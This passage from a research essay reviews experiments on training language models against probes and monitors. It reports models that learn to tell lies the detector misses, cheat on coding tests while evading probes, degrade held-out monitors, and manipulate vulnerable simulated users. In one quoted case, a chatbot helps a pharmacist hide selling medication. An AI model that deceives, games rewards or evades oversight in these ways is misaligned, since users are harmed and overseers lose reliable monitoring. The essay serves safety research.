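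- an adversary, which used the same numbers to guess a protected attribute, such as the author's race.

Elazar and Goldberg trained an adversary to predict race labels from an encoder's representations, and trained the encoder with the adversary's reversed gradient so that those predictions would fail. The encoder minimised the main task's loss minus the adversary's loss weighted by λ. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time.

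Elazar and Goldberg's encoder still represented race after adversarial training, though a designer watching the adversary would have concluded otherwise. The adversary did no better than chance during training, and its accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the original training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

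The other attributes and tasks gave similar results. In the table, the mention task was to tell whether a tweet had addressed another user.

| Main task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy, ordinary encoder | New classifier's accuracy, encoder trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
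| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training did remove some of the information, including more than half of the classifier's accuracy above chance in the case of sentiment and race, but the adversary's score was a poor measure of how much remained. One likely reason is that the encoder only had to make the current adversary fail. It could keep changing its representation, so the adversary was always slightly out of date, whereas the new classifier could train on a fixed representation for as long as necessary.

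To remove more of the attribute information, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, used up to ten adversaries at once, restarted the adversary at intervals, and gave it more layers. Using five adversaries reduced the recovery of race on the sentiment task to 54.8%, the best result for that pair. With ten, the network could not learn the main task, and with λ at 5 it could not learn sentiment. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed an attribute completely. When they unbalanced the data so that race correlated with sentiment, larger adversaries left more race information behind than the standard one.

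Some of what remained came from rare words typical of one group. These words had received few updates, so they stayed informative. A recommender could have the same problem with unusual interests that reveal a reader's politics.

The encoder was tiny by today's standards, and the experiment didn't show that the leftover information affected the main task. The test was also easy in one way, since sentiment has little to do with race and the network gained little by keeping race information, whereas a recommender needs information about its readers' preferences. On the other hand, the encoder received gradients through the adversary at every step, and a penalty in the reward doesn't provide those.

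The result bears on whether to retrain a probe as the agent changes. Retraining corrects for drift, but Nanda expects that repeating it would eventually produce representations that no probe can read easily, whereas after training against a frozen probe a designer can probably fit a new one. A commenter instead proposed recomputing the probe at every step and also differentiating through its construction, so that the probe would move with the information. The commenter acknowledged that the network might still encode the information non-linearly. Elazar and Goldberg used a non-linear adversary that kept learning throughout training, and a new classifier still found information that the adversary had missed.

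### Erasing a concept by formula

Later researchers tried to calculate what to remove instead of training a network to remove it. The best-known method is *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which guarantees *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower expected loss than one that always gives the same answer.

They proved that this holds exactly when every group has the same average activations. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average, so if the averages coincide, it has nothing to work with on average. For any convex loss, which covers the usual ones, the variation around that average can only make the predictor worse. To equalise the averages while changing the activations as little as possible, LEACE replaces *h* with

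*h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, the formula removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

The guarantee doesn't cover every way of telling the two groups apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank people from the two groups differently when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose 75% of partisan readers score +1 and the rest score −3, while 75% of other readers score −1 and the rest score +3. Both groups average zero, but calling everyone above zero partisan would be right 75% of the time. The formula also doesn't remove information encoded non-linearly, such as in two activations whose signs match only for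 partisan readers.

Later training can recover some of what erasure removes. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used the representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap in accuracy between men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted classifier treated men and women differently in other ways, even though the representations still satisfied the erasure guarantee.

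Belrose and colleagues left open the main question for a designer who wants to build such a constraint into training, which is whether gradient descent would "circumvent" it by encoding the attribute non-linearly. They also conjectured that reliably protecting against every non-linear classifier would destroy useful information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

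Non-linear erasure has improved since. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used the same tweets as Elazar and Goldberg, with a larger language model. After the best earlier methods, non-linear classifiers still predicted race with accuracy 9 to 13 percentage points above chance. Their method, which gradually reduces a general measure of statistical dependence, brought that accuracy down to about chance. When they specified which task to preserve, little accuracy was lost on sentiment or mentions. The loss was greater when they didn't, and grew when race and sentiment were correlated in the data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a theoretical guarantee against non-linear classifiers, for representations that keep everything except the attribute and are statistically independent of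 it.

These methods edit the representations of a trained model, so a designer who resumed training would have to check the result again. They also solve a somewhat different problem, since the news app needs information about a reader's taste for politics to recommend anything she wants. Erasing that information would make its recommendations worse without preventing it from making her anxious. A better target for erasure would be the app's prediction of how each post will *change* her taste, if the designer could separate it from the taste itself. That may be hard in a network that predicts her clicks next month, because those clicks depend on what she will want by then.

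## Experiments that used probes of honesty and factuality in training

Designers need experiments to tell whether training against a probe will change a model's behaviour or teach it to evade the probe. Researchers have run such experiments with probes for lies, false claims, cheating and toxic language, but apparently not with probes for what a user wants. These cases are easier than preferences because someone can check whether a reply was a lie. Even so, only some of the experiments produced more honest models, while others produced models that lied most of the time without setting off the probe.

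### A reward for undetected lies

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply to the same question. In one example, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counted as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicted it.

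The experiment imagines a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a reassuring lie to the truth because they don't notice the lie. Expensive reviewers do notice, but the company can't afford to show them everything, so it uses a lie detector to choose which replies they see. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of the examples. They then simulated the reviewers' choices from three rewards:

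- 2 for a lie that the detector missed;
- 1 for the truth;
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught.

With these rewards, a simulated reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The detector affected training only through the reviewers' choices.

Suppose the detector catches a share *t* of all lies. A model that can't tell which lies will get through earns, on average,

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

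for each lie, and 1 for each truthful reply. Lying then pays only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. If a model profits from lying against a better detector, it must have learned which lies the detector misses.

### On-policy and off-policy training

Cundy and Gleave used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an *on-policy* method, which means the model learns from outputs it has just produced. The model writes eight replies to each question, a second network called the *reward model* scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Cundy and Gleave had trained the reward model to predict the reviewers' choices.

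In *off-policy* training, the model learns from existing outputs and writes nothing new. Their off-policy method was DPO (direct preference optimisation), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

A news app learns on-policy if it tries out feeds and adjusts to the clicks they get, and off-policy if it learns only from records of feeds that another system chose. An app that learns on-policy can find a trick that gets clicks and then repeat it.

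The results under GRPO depended sharply on the detector's *true positive rate*, the share of lies it caught. When this rate was above about 90%, the trained models were mostly honest. When it was below about 70–75%, they lied in more than 85% of replies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. At a rate of 70%, lies chosen at random would receive an average reward of −0.1, compared with 1 for the truth, so these models had evidently learned which lies the detector would miss.

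Models trained with DPO on the same labels lied less than 25% of the time when the detector had a realistic true positive rate. They gradually lied more often as the detector got worse, roughly tracking how often the labels favoured a lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these models learned the reviewers' general preference for lies but were largely unable to tailor their replies to the detector.

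Off-policy training is only a partial answer. On-policy methods usually perform better, so a designer who avoids them may lose some of the improvement she wants. Repeating DPO several times, with new pairs collected from the latest model each time, would presumably bring back some of the exploration.

The honesty seen at high true positive rates may also be fragile. When the detector catches nearly every lie, the training data contain few undetected lies, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn what they have in common. Cundy and Gleave tried a reward model that learned directly from the three reward values, which needs fewer examples. With this reward model, GRPO needed a better detector to produce honest models. They expect larger models to need fewer examples too, although models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend.

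### False alarms

In the main experiment, an expensive reviewer checks every reply that the detector flags, so a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't lower an honest reply's reward. A probe penalty usually has no such reviewer, so a false alarm reduces the model's reward for an honest reply.

Cundy and Gleave ran a preliminary version without the second check, in which every flagged reply received −1. Models were again mostly honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but lying became more common as that share rose from 90% towards 100%. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave suspect that these false alarms gave the reward model extra information about how the detector worked.

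So making a probe more sensitive may not make training safer. For the news app, the probe's false alarms would include good arguments that change a reader's mind.

### Staying close to an honest model

GRPO also included a *KL penalty*, which keeps the policy's outputs statistically close to those of a reference model. Training maximised

*R* − β*D*

where *R* is the reward, *D* measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight. The reference was a version of the same model that Cundy and Gleave had briefly trained on the preferred replies, and it had not learned to lie much.

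With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the outcome depended largely on the weight of this penalty, β. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β rose. Changing β made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. At the lowest weights, the replies became repetitive enough for a designer to notice, but they stayed varied and fluent at the default weight of 0.1.

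This protection depends on an honest reference model. If the news app's reference were a recommender that already manipulated readers, the KL penalty would keep the new policy close to that manipulative behavior. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models have been using weaker ones.

### Evasion through the choice of words

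Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not on those of the trained model. The trained model could therefore lower the detector's score for its lies only by writing different lies. The experiment shows that the models evaded the detector through their choice of text, but it can't show whether they also learned to hide deception in their own activations.

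The models' lies were still partly detectable. One GRPO model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its replies. Almost all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above ordinary truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms.

*Drop the Act* (2026) proposes a similar use of a frozen copy, to discourage a model from writing more reasoning once it could already give the right answer. A fixed probe reads the copy's activations, and a filter removes the reward from attempts the probe flags.

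### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues used rewards from probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to produce fewer *hallucinations*, false claims that a model states as fact. One probe found the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it.

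Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, ran on a frozen copy of the model and scored the result. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by the frozen copy's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic. Prasad and colleagues had trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked the claims with web searches.

The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%, which they divide into three parts:

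- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from false claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted.

These figures depend on having the model write 32 versions of each correction and using the reward probes to help choose the best. Only the 10-point change measures how training affected the model's ordinary answers. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve simply by making fewer claims.

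Much of the remaining reduction didn't require training against a probe. The trained model achieved a 31% reduction without inserted corrections, and the untrained model did about as well with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

Prasad and colleagues used a single training run to check whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The probes were about as good as before at choosing among corrections, but this is a narrower test than looking for every kind of false claim. The researchers conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, though they say more training might change that. Gemini also graded the final answers, so a consistent error in its judgements could have affected both the training labels and the result, although the researchers checked many of those judgements by hand.

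### From three runs to ten

Code gives a clearer test of cheating, because a program either passes the real tests or fails them. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post from the project that led to the study by Wong and colleagues, describes training Qwen3-4B on the same kind of programming problems, with tests that the model could overwrite. Without a safeguard, the trained model cheated on about 79% of problems. When training penalized answers that a linear probe flagged, the model cheated on 0% in all three training runs.

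The probe was about 80% accurate during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors did worse, averaging 15% cheating, with one failed run out of three. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have picked up early signs of cheating, but does not confirm it. When the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, one of the three runs ended in cheating.

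Wong and colleagues later used ten runs per setting and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Most runs with an ordinary probe penalty now ended in cheating. Their standard probe was also trained on other datasets, whereas the earlier study's probe was trained on answers to the same kind of problem. When they fitted a probe to answers from three of their own unmonitored runs, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones.

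These probes read the trained model's own activations, so the model could evade them either by writing answers that the probe missed or by changing its representations. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues compared the probe's readings on the trained model and the original model for the same answers. The model first learned to write cheating answers that the probe missed even on the original model. After cheating had become common, the readings on the trained model fell below those on the original, so its representations had changed too.

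No gradient passed through the probe in this experiment, so the output term alone was enough to shift the representations. Keeping the probe out of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate.

Even a successful safeguard could hide such a shift. In the seven new runs, the probe fitted to the model's own cheating suppressed that cheating, but its scores, which range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.32 lower on the trained model than on the original. The difference was zero in repeats of the runs that supplied the probe's data.

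### How hard to push

Wong and colleagues also varied the size and form of the penalty. Light penalties were too weak to stop cheating, so the models cheated without evading the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but with probes they also tended to shift the models' representations more. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's reading and had the heaviest weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

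Discarding answers that the probe flagged avoided the shift in representations, because the model got no reward for lowering the probe's reading on the remaining answers. The model could still learn from cheating answers that the probe missed.

A true positive rate measured before training can also overstate how much a probe will catch during training. When a model wrote short biographies, the probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model began exploiting the reward. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold, used easier subjects and discarded flagged answers, but together these changes reduced hallucination by only 9 percentage points. Similar changes worked much better for a medical chatbot that had learned to agree with its patients.

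### Updating the probe

If a fixed probe becomes unreliable as the model changes, a designer can keep refitting it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by adding the probe's reading to the loss as a penalty. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while models kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probes after every step, harmful compliance fell substantially.

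Training with probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest on prompts that pressured it to contradict its own stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that each had to give an acceptable reading. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the training checkpoint was chosen by its score on the same test. A KL penalty kept the model close to the original on harmless requests, and its general abilities changed little.

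After training, new linear probes could still tell honest from dishonest text with an AUC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before. This is better than Nanda expected for repeated retraining. But the researchers fitted and tested these probes on a fixed collection of honest and dishonest replies. The result shows that the trained model still represented the difference in those replies, but it doesn't show that a probe would catch the lies the model continued to write.

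Lowering the probe's reading didn't always produce the intended behaviour. The models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused openly. Instead, they changed the subject, wrote useless instructions, or produced broken text. Training against a harmfulness probe can steer a model away from a bad answer without teaching it a good one. The honesty-trained model did better, and typically challenged the false premise in the prompt.

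Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two uses of a probe in training a small model, Gemma-3-1B. When the probe chose the preferred replies for DPO, toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and newly fitted probes still had an AUC of 0.926. When the model was trained to imitate toxic comments, toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%, and with the probe's output added to the loss, the figure was still 35%. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies.

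### Detectors kept out of training

Designers often plan to train against one detector and keep another as a check. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from the research group Aether, tested whether the second detector stays reliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems while penalising it with either a probe or a language model that rated how suspicious its answers were. They then measured how this affected the detectors they hadn't used in training.

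They say training has *evaded* a detector if cheating now gets lower scores, and has *degraded* it if the detector has become worse at separating cheating from honest work. The designer may still be able to use an evaded detector by resetting its threshold, but a degraded one has lost information.

Training against a probe sometimes made the language-model monitors less accurate, and training against a weak language-model monitor sometimes did the same to the probes. In one run, the AUC of a strong monitor that wasn't used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810, because honest answers had also started to look suspicious. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so changes in the model's writing were enough to make them less accurate. The experiment used only one model and one task, and the results for individual pairs of detectors were very uncertain. Still, if the news app's designer keeps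 a separate anxiety probe as a check, she can't assume it will stay accurate when she trains against the taste probe.

### Which conditions favoured honesty

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Detector | Source of training outputs | Tie to a reference model | Good alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Catches less than about 70% of lies | The model itself | KL penalty, with a large effect | Truth, worth half an undetected lie | Over 85% lies |
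| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Realistic true positive rates | Existing pairs | KL penalty, with little effect | The same | Under 25% lies |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward probes on a frozen copy | The model itself | Frozen copy also rates legibility and relevance | Correct or retract the claim | 58% fewer hallucinations, 10 points from the model itself |
| Wong and colleagues, standard probe | Fitted to other datasets | The model itself | KL penalty | Solve a hard problem | Most runs cheat |
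| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, honesty | Updated after every step | The model itself | KL penalty on harmless requests | Challenge the false premise | Honesty up from 0.47 to 0.63–0.75 |

Cundy and Gleave provide the strongest evidence about the effect of each condition, because they varied the detector, the training method and the KL penalty within one set-up. Comparisons between studies provide weaker evidence. Of the four studies that let a model learn from its own outputs, two got better behaviour, so this kind of training doesn't always lead to evasion.

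Whether training rewarded the bad behaviour may explain much of this. Cundy and Gleave's reviewers preferred undetected lies, and the coding task gave full reward for undetected cheating, so evading the detector let the model keep the reward. Prasad and colleagues offered no separate reward for false claims, and the honesty training of Qwen3-14B offered none for lying. Without such a reward, stopping the bad behaviour may be easier to learn than evading the detector. But the lack of a reward isn't enough by itself to prevent evasion, because models trained against frozen harmfulness probes evaded them even though nothing rewarded harmful replies.

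A recommender that is rewarded for every click is closer to the first two cases. If manipulation brings more clicks, a probe penalty has to work against the main reward. The news app may also have no good alternative to manipulation for some readers, whereas Cundy and Gleave's models could always tell the truth.

### From lies to preferences

In all these experiments, someone could check for what the probe was supposed to detect. Cundy and Gleave compared replies with the facts in the conversation, Prasad and colleagues used web searches, and the coding studies ran the real tests. To label a post as manipulative, a designer would need to know how the reader's preferences would have developed without it and whether it changed them by bypassing her judgement, which even an expensive reviewer couldn't look up.

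Influence is a matter of degree, and nearly every post changes a reader slightly, whereas a statement in Cundy and Gleave's dataset either contradicts the record or doesn't. Suppose a probe scores a reader's taste for partisan politics from 0 to 1, and the system penalises any post that the designer expects to move that score by more than 0.1. Ten posts that each move it by 0.05 could together shift it by 0.5 without being penalised.

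A penalty proportional to the predicted change would count the small steps, but it would also penalise ordinary, harmless influence. Proportional penalties also made some of Wong and colleagues' models collapse. The true positive rate depends on how much influence counts as manipulation, so there is no reason to expect the news app to become honest at the same 70–75% rate that mattered for lies.

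A frozen copy can detect a lie by reading the reply and the conversation before it, but a change in taste happens in the reader, perhaps weeks later and after many posts that are individually harmless. Testing a preference probe therefore requires people, or simulated users, whose preferences researchers can measure before and after the model tries to influence them.

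## Experiments on influence over users

No published study appears to have trained an agent against a probe of its users' preferences and then looked for other kinds of manipulation. The closest experiments each cover part of this test. In one, chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users for approval while a second model filtered out the manipulation it detected. Two others used a model's internals to penalise sycophancy, and another penalised a simulated recommender for changing its users' tastes.

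### Training chatbots on approval

Williams and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2024 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They built four settings, divided into 28 narrower scenarios such as gambling or hotel reservations, and used another language model to generate about 128,000 opening situations.

Training went in rounds:

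1. The chatbot talked with simulated users for one or two turns.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which needs separate good and bad examples rather than matched pairs, made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.
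5. The updated chatbot began the next round, until the ratings stopped rising.

Training was therefore on-policy, since each round used the newest chatbot's own conversations.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful and approves of support for it | To encourage the user |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
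| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will enjoy it at first | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction was considering selling medication from the pharmacy to pay for more cards. The trained chatbot called this "more like a temporary loan" and advised her on keeping the inventory straight so nobody would notice.

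The chatbots learned such behaviour within a few rounds, although they could discover it only through random variation in their replies. Gemma-2 models also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

The advice setting comes closest to a change of preference, because users start out undecided and the chatbot makes them more likely to act. But Williams and colleagues didn't track what users wanted. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to preferences or values. They also acknowledge that the settings are somewhat unrealistic, since the booking tool failed every time and harmful choices led to good experiences. The experiments were designed to test whether this behaviour can emerge, and don't measure how common it is.

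### Finding the vulnerable few

In real therapy-style conversations, many people would probably prefer honest advice to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed vulnerable users with users who rewarded good advice. The chatbot still learned to single out the vulnerable users, even when they made up only 2% of the total.

The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users without hints of gullibility in their background notes. In a follow-up, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with users described as gullible. When the opening situations were identical, so the chatbot had to infer from the conversation who was vulnerable, it behaved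 harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

This kind of targeting would barely affect a penalty on the average change in users' preferences. If a chatbot moved the probe's reading by 0.5 for the vulnerable 2% and didn't change it for anyone else, the average would move by 0.01. A preference probe might also not capture the cue the chatbot uses to choose its targets, such as a favourite colour.

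### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. This may be because few of the examples resemble a gullible user asking for permission to gamble, so a chatbot can learn from them and still encourage that user.

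They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a short instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a longer set of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a strict threshold;
- the short instruction again, but with the rejected conversations used as bad examples instead of thrown away.

The filters often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, they removed much of the harmful behaviour from the training data, but the chatbot could still become consistently harmful by learning from borderline conversations that had passed the filters. In the booking and advice settings, the harmful behaviour was subtler and the filters missed more of it.

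### From lying to discouragement

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York given the weather.

This is the closest observed case of rerouted influence. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so hiding the error still improved its ratings. Once the filter blocked the lie, training favoured another way of hiding the error that the filter was worse at recognising. Williams and colleagues also trained chatbots without the filter, so they could attribute the shift to it. Those chatbots sometimes discouraged users too, so the tactic existed without the filter. The filter made it more useful relative to lying, much as the penalty did for anxiety in the news app example.

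The experiment differs from training against a preference probe in three ways. The filter used the text of the conversation, not the chatbot's activations, so the chatbot could evade it only by writing something different. It also detected harm in general rather than a change in one variable. Most versions removed flagged conversations, whereas a probe penalty would lower their reward.

Penalising a preference probe's reading might even have pushed the chatbot from discouragement back to lying, though nobody has tested this. The probe would miss the false confirmation, because the user still wants the same trip, but it could detect that a discouraged user no longer wants to travel.

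The users in Williams and colleagues' experiments were also simulated, by prompted language models. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that language models simply prompted to play a person do not reproduce the way people's beliefs change during a conversation. The lie would probably still work on real customers, since they can't see a failed tool call either. It is harder to judge how readily people would give up a trip because of a remark about the weather.

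*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence from real feedback. It describes chatbots trained partly on a prediction of whether users would give a message a "love" reaction. The researchers tested three versions in a live product, each on at least a million prompts. Giving the prediction more weight increased love reactions, but the version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This behavior games feedback from real people, though it isn't obviously manipulation.

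### Tests that missed the change

Standard safety tests can miss a chatbot that has learned to manipulate. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark on their trained chatbots, and the scores often hardly changed, even when every user in training had been exploitable. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. These benchmarks don't include the cues that identify a vulnerable user, so the chatbot has little occasion to misbehave.

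Mixing in safety data made this worse, because it improved the benchmark scores without making the therapy chatbot less harmful. A developer who relied on the scores would have thought the safety data had worked.

A language model that judged conversations from the training settings did better. It detected the harmful replies in the therapy and politics settings, but often missed those in the booking and advice settings. Only the developer can run this check, because it requires conversations like those used in training.

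Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues let a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Training had never rewarded or penalised this reasoning. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

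### Penalising sycophancy from the inside

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a linear probe's sycophancy score from a reward model's score for each reply. The probe took the reward model's activations as input, not the chatbot's.

They trained the probe on about 400 examples. Some were survey questions on which any agreement with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these would penalise all agreement, even agreement that the earth is round, so they added questions about whether a film review was positive, where agreeing counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. They weighted the probe's penalty so that it varied three-quarters as much as the ordinary reward across replies to the same request.

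Papadatos and Freedman had a chatbot write up to 32 replies and picked the one with the highest score, rather than training the chatbot against this score. To measure sycophancy, they asked for comments on a poem once with no opinion, once saying that the user liked it, and once saying that the user disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive with each opinion than with none. For Starling-LM, an existing chatbot, they were more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 percentage points.

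In the main experiment, on 300 poems, choosing from more replies widened this gap when using the ordinary reward and narrowed it when the penalty was included. Papadatos and Freedman plot the reduction but don't state its size. With a second, smaller reward model, the ordinary reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further, so evidently not all reward models favour flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often leave unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both together make chatbots more sycophantic.

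The experiment provides little evidence about whether manipulation moves elsewhere. No weights changed, and a choice among 32 replies offers few chances to find one that exploits the probe's errors. The experiment measured only flattery about poems, so the chosen replies could have influenced users in other ways without affecting the result. The method also may not work for every fault in a reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from reward models reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and position, but that other failures were too complex for this to work well.

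In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the chatbot itself. They studied OLMo 3, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO, although a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training examples. The preferred replies mostly came from a large model that was more than ten times as sycophantic as the small model that wrote the rejected replies. The chatbot may have picked up this difference from the data as a whole.

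Their penalty was on the model's *use* of sycophancy. Let *s* be how strongly the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one, *h* its activations at one layer, and *v* a direction that represents sycophancy. They penalised the square of

(∂*s*/∂*h* · *v*)(*h* · *v*)

The first factor is how much the model's preference between the replies would change if its activations moved along *v*. If this factor is zero, there is no penalty, even if the model still represents sycophancy. The penalty is therefore closer to cutting a causal path than to penalising a probe's reading. But the product is also zero if the activations have no component along *v*, so training can satisfy the penalty by removing the information or moving it elsewhere. Fel and colleagues saw both happen in a test on image classifiers. When they kept penalising the original direction for a picture's background, the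 network began to encode the background along another direction.

On OLMo 3, the penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved most of DPO's gains in other abilities. Removing suspicious examples or penalising individual replies did no better than training less. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The AUC of the original sycophancy direction fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still separated sycophantic from honest replies perfectly.

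Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking a factual multiple-choice question, telling the model that its answer was wrong, and recording how often it changed the answer. A model that passes this test could still flatter a user or leave out bad news. Their penalty, like Papadatos and Freedman's, targeted how the model responds to users rather than what those users want.

### Penalising changes in taste

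The 2022 recommender simulation by Carroll and colleagues penalised changes in users' preferences. It estimated those preferences with a neural network outside the recommender. This network was trained on records of what 7,500 simulated users had seen and chosen over ten steps.

This network was given no data on users' tastes. It estimated each user's taste at the next step, and a fixed formula turned the estimate into a prediction of what the user would choose. Training used the errors in these predictions to improve the estimates. By feeding simulated choices back into the network, Carroll and colleagues could also predict how tastes would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. The method needs an assumption about how people choose, given their tastes, but the estimates remained fairly accurate when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

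The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three scores for the items its users chose:

- their value according to users' current tastes;
- their value according to users' starting tastes;
- their value according to the tastes users would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random.

A recommender trained this way might exploit errors in the estimated tastes, as a chatbot might exploit errors in a probe. Carroll and colleagues could check for this because they had simulated the original users and so knew their true tastes. They trained recommenders entirely on users simulated by the neural network, then tested them on the original simulated users.

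| Recommender | Tastes used for scoring | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Starting tastes | −0.80 | −1.24 |
| No penalty | Tastes after random items | 1.48 | −1.83 |
| Penalty | Starting tastes | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Penalty | Tastes after random items | 4.41 | 4.43 |

The penalised recommender's true scores were at least as good as the estimates, so it had not learned to exploit the estimate. The estimate was much less reliable for the unpenalised recommender, whose estimated score was positive while its true score was clearly negative. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

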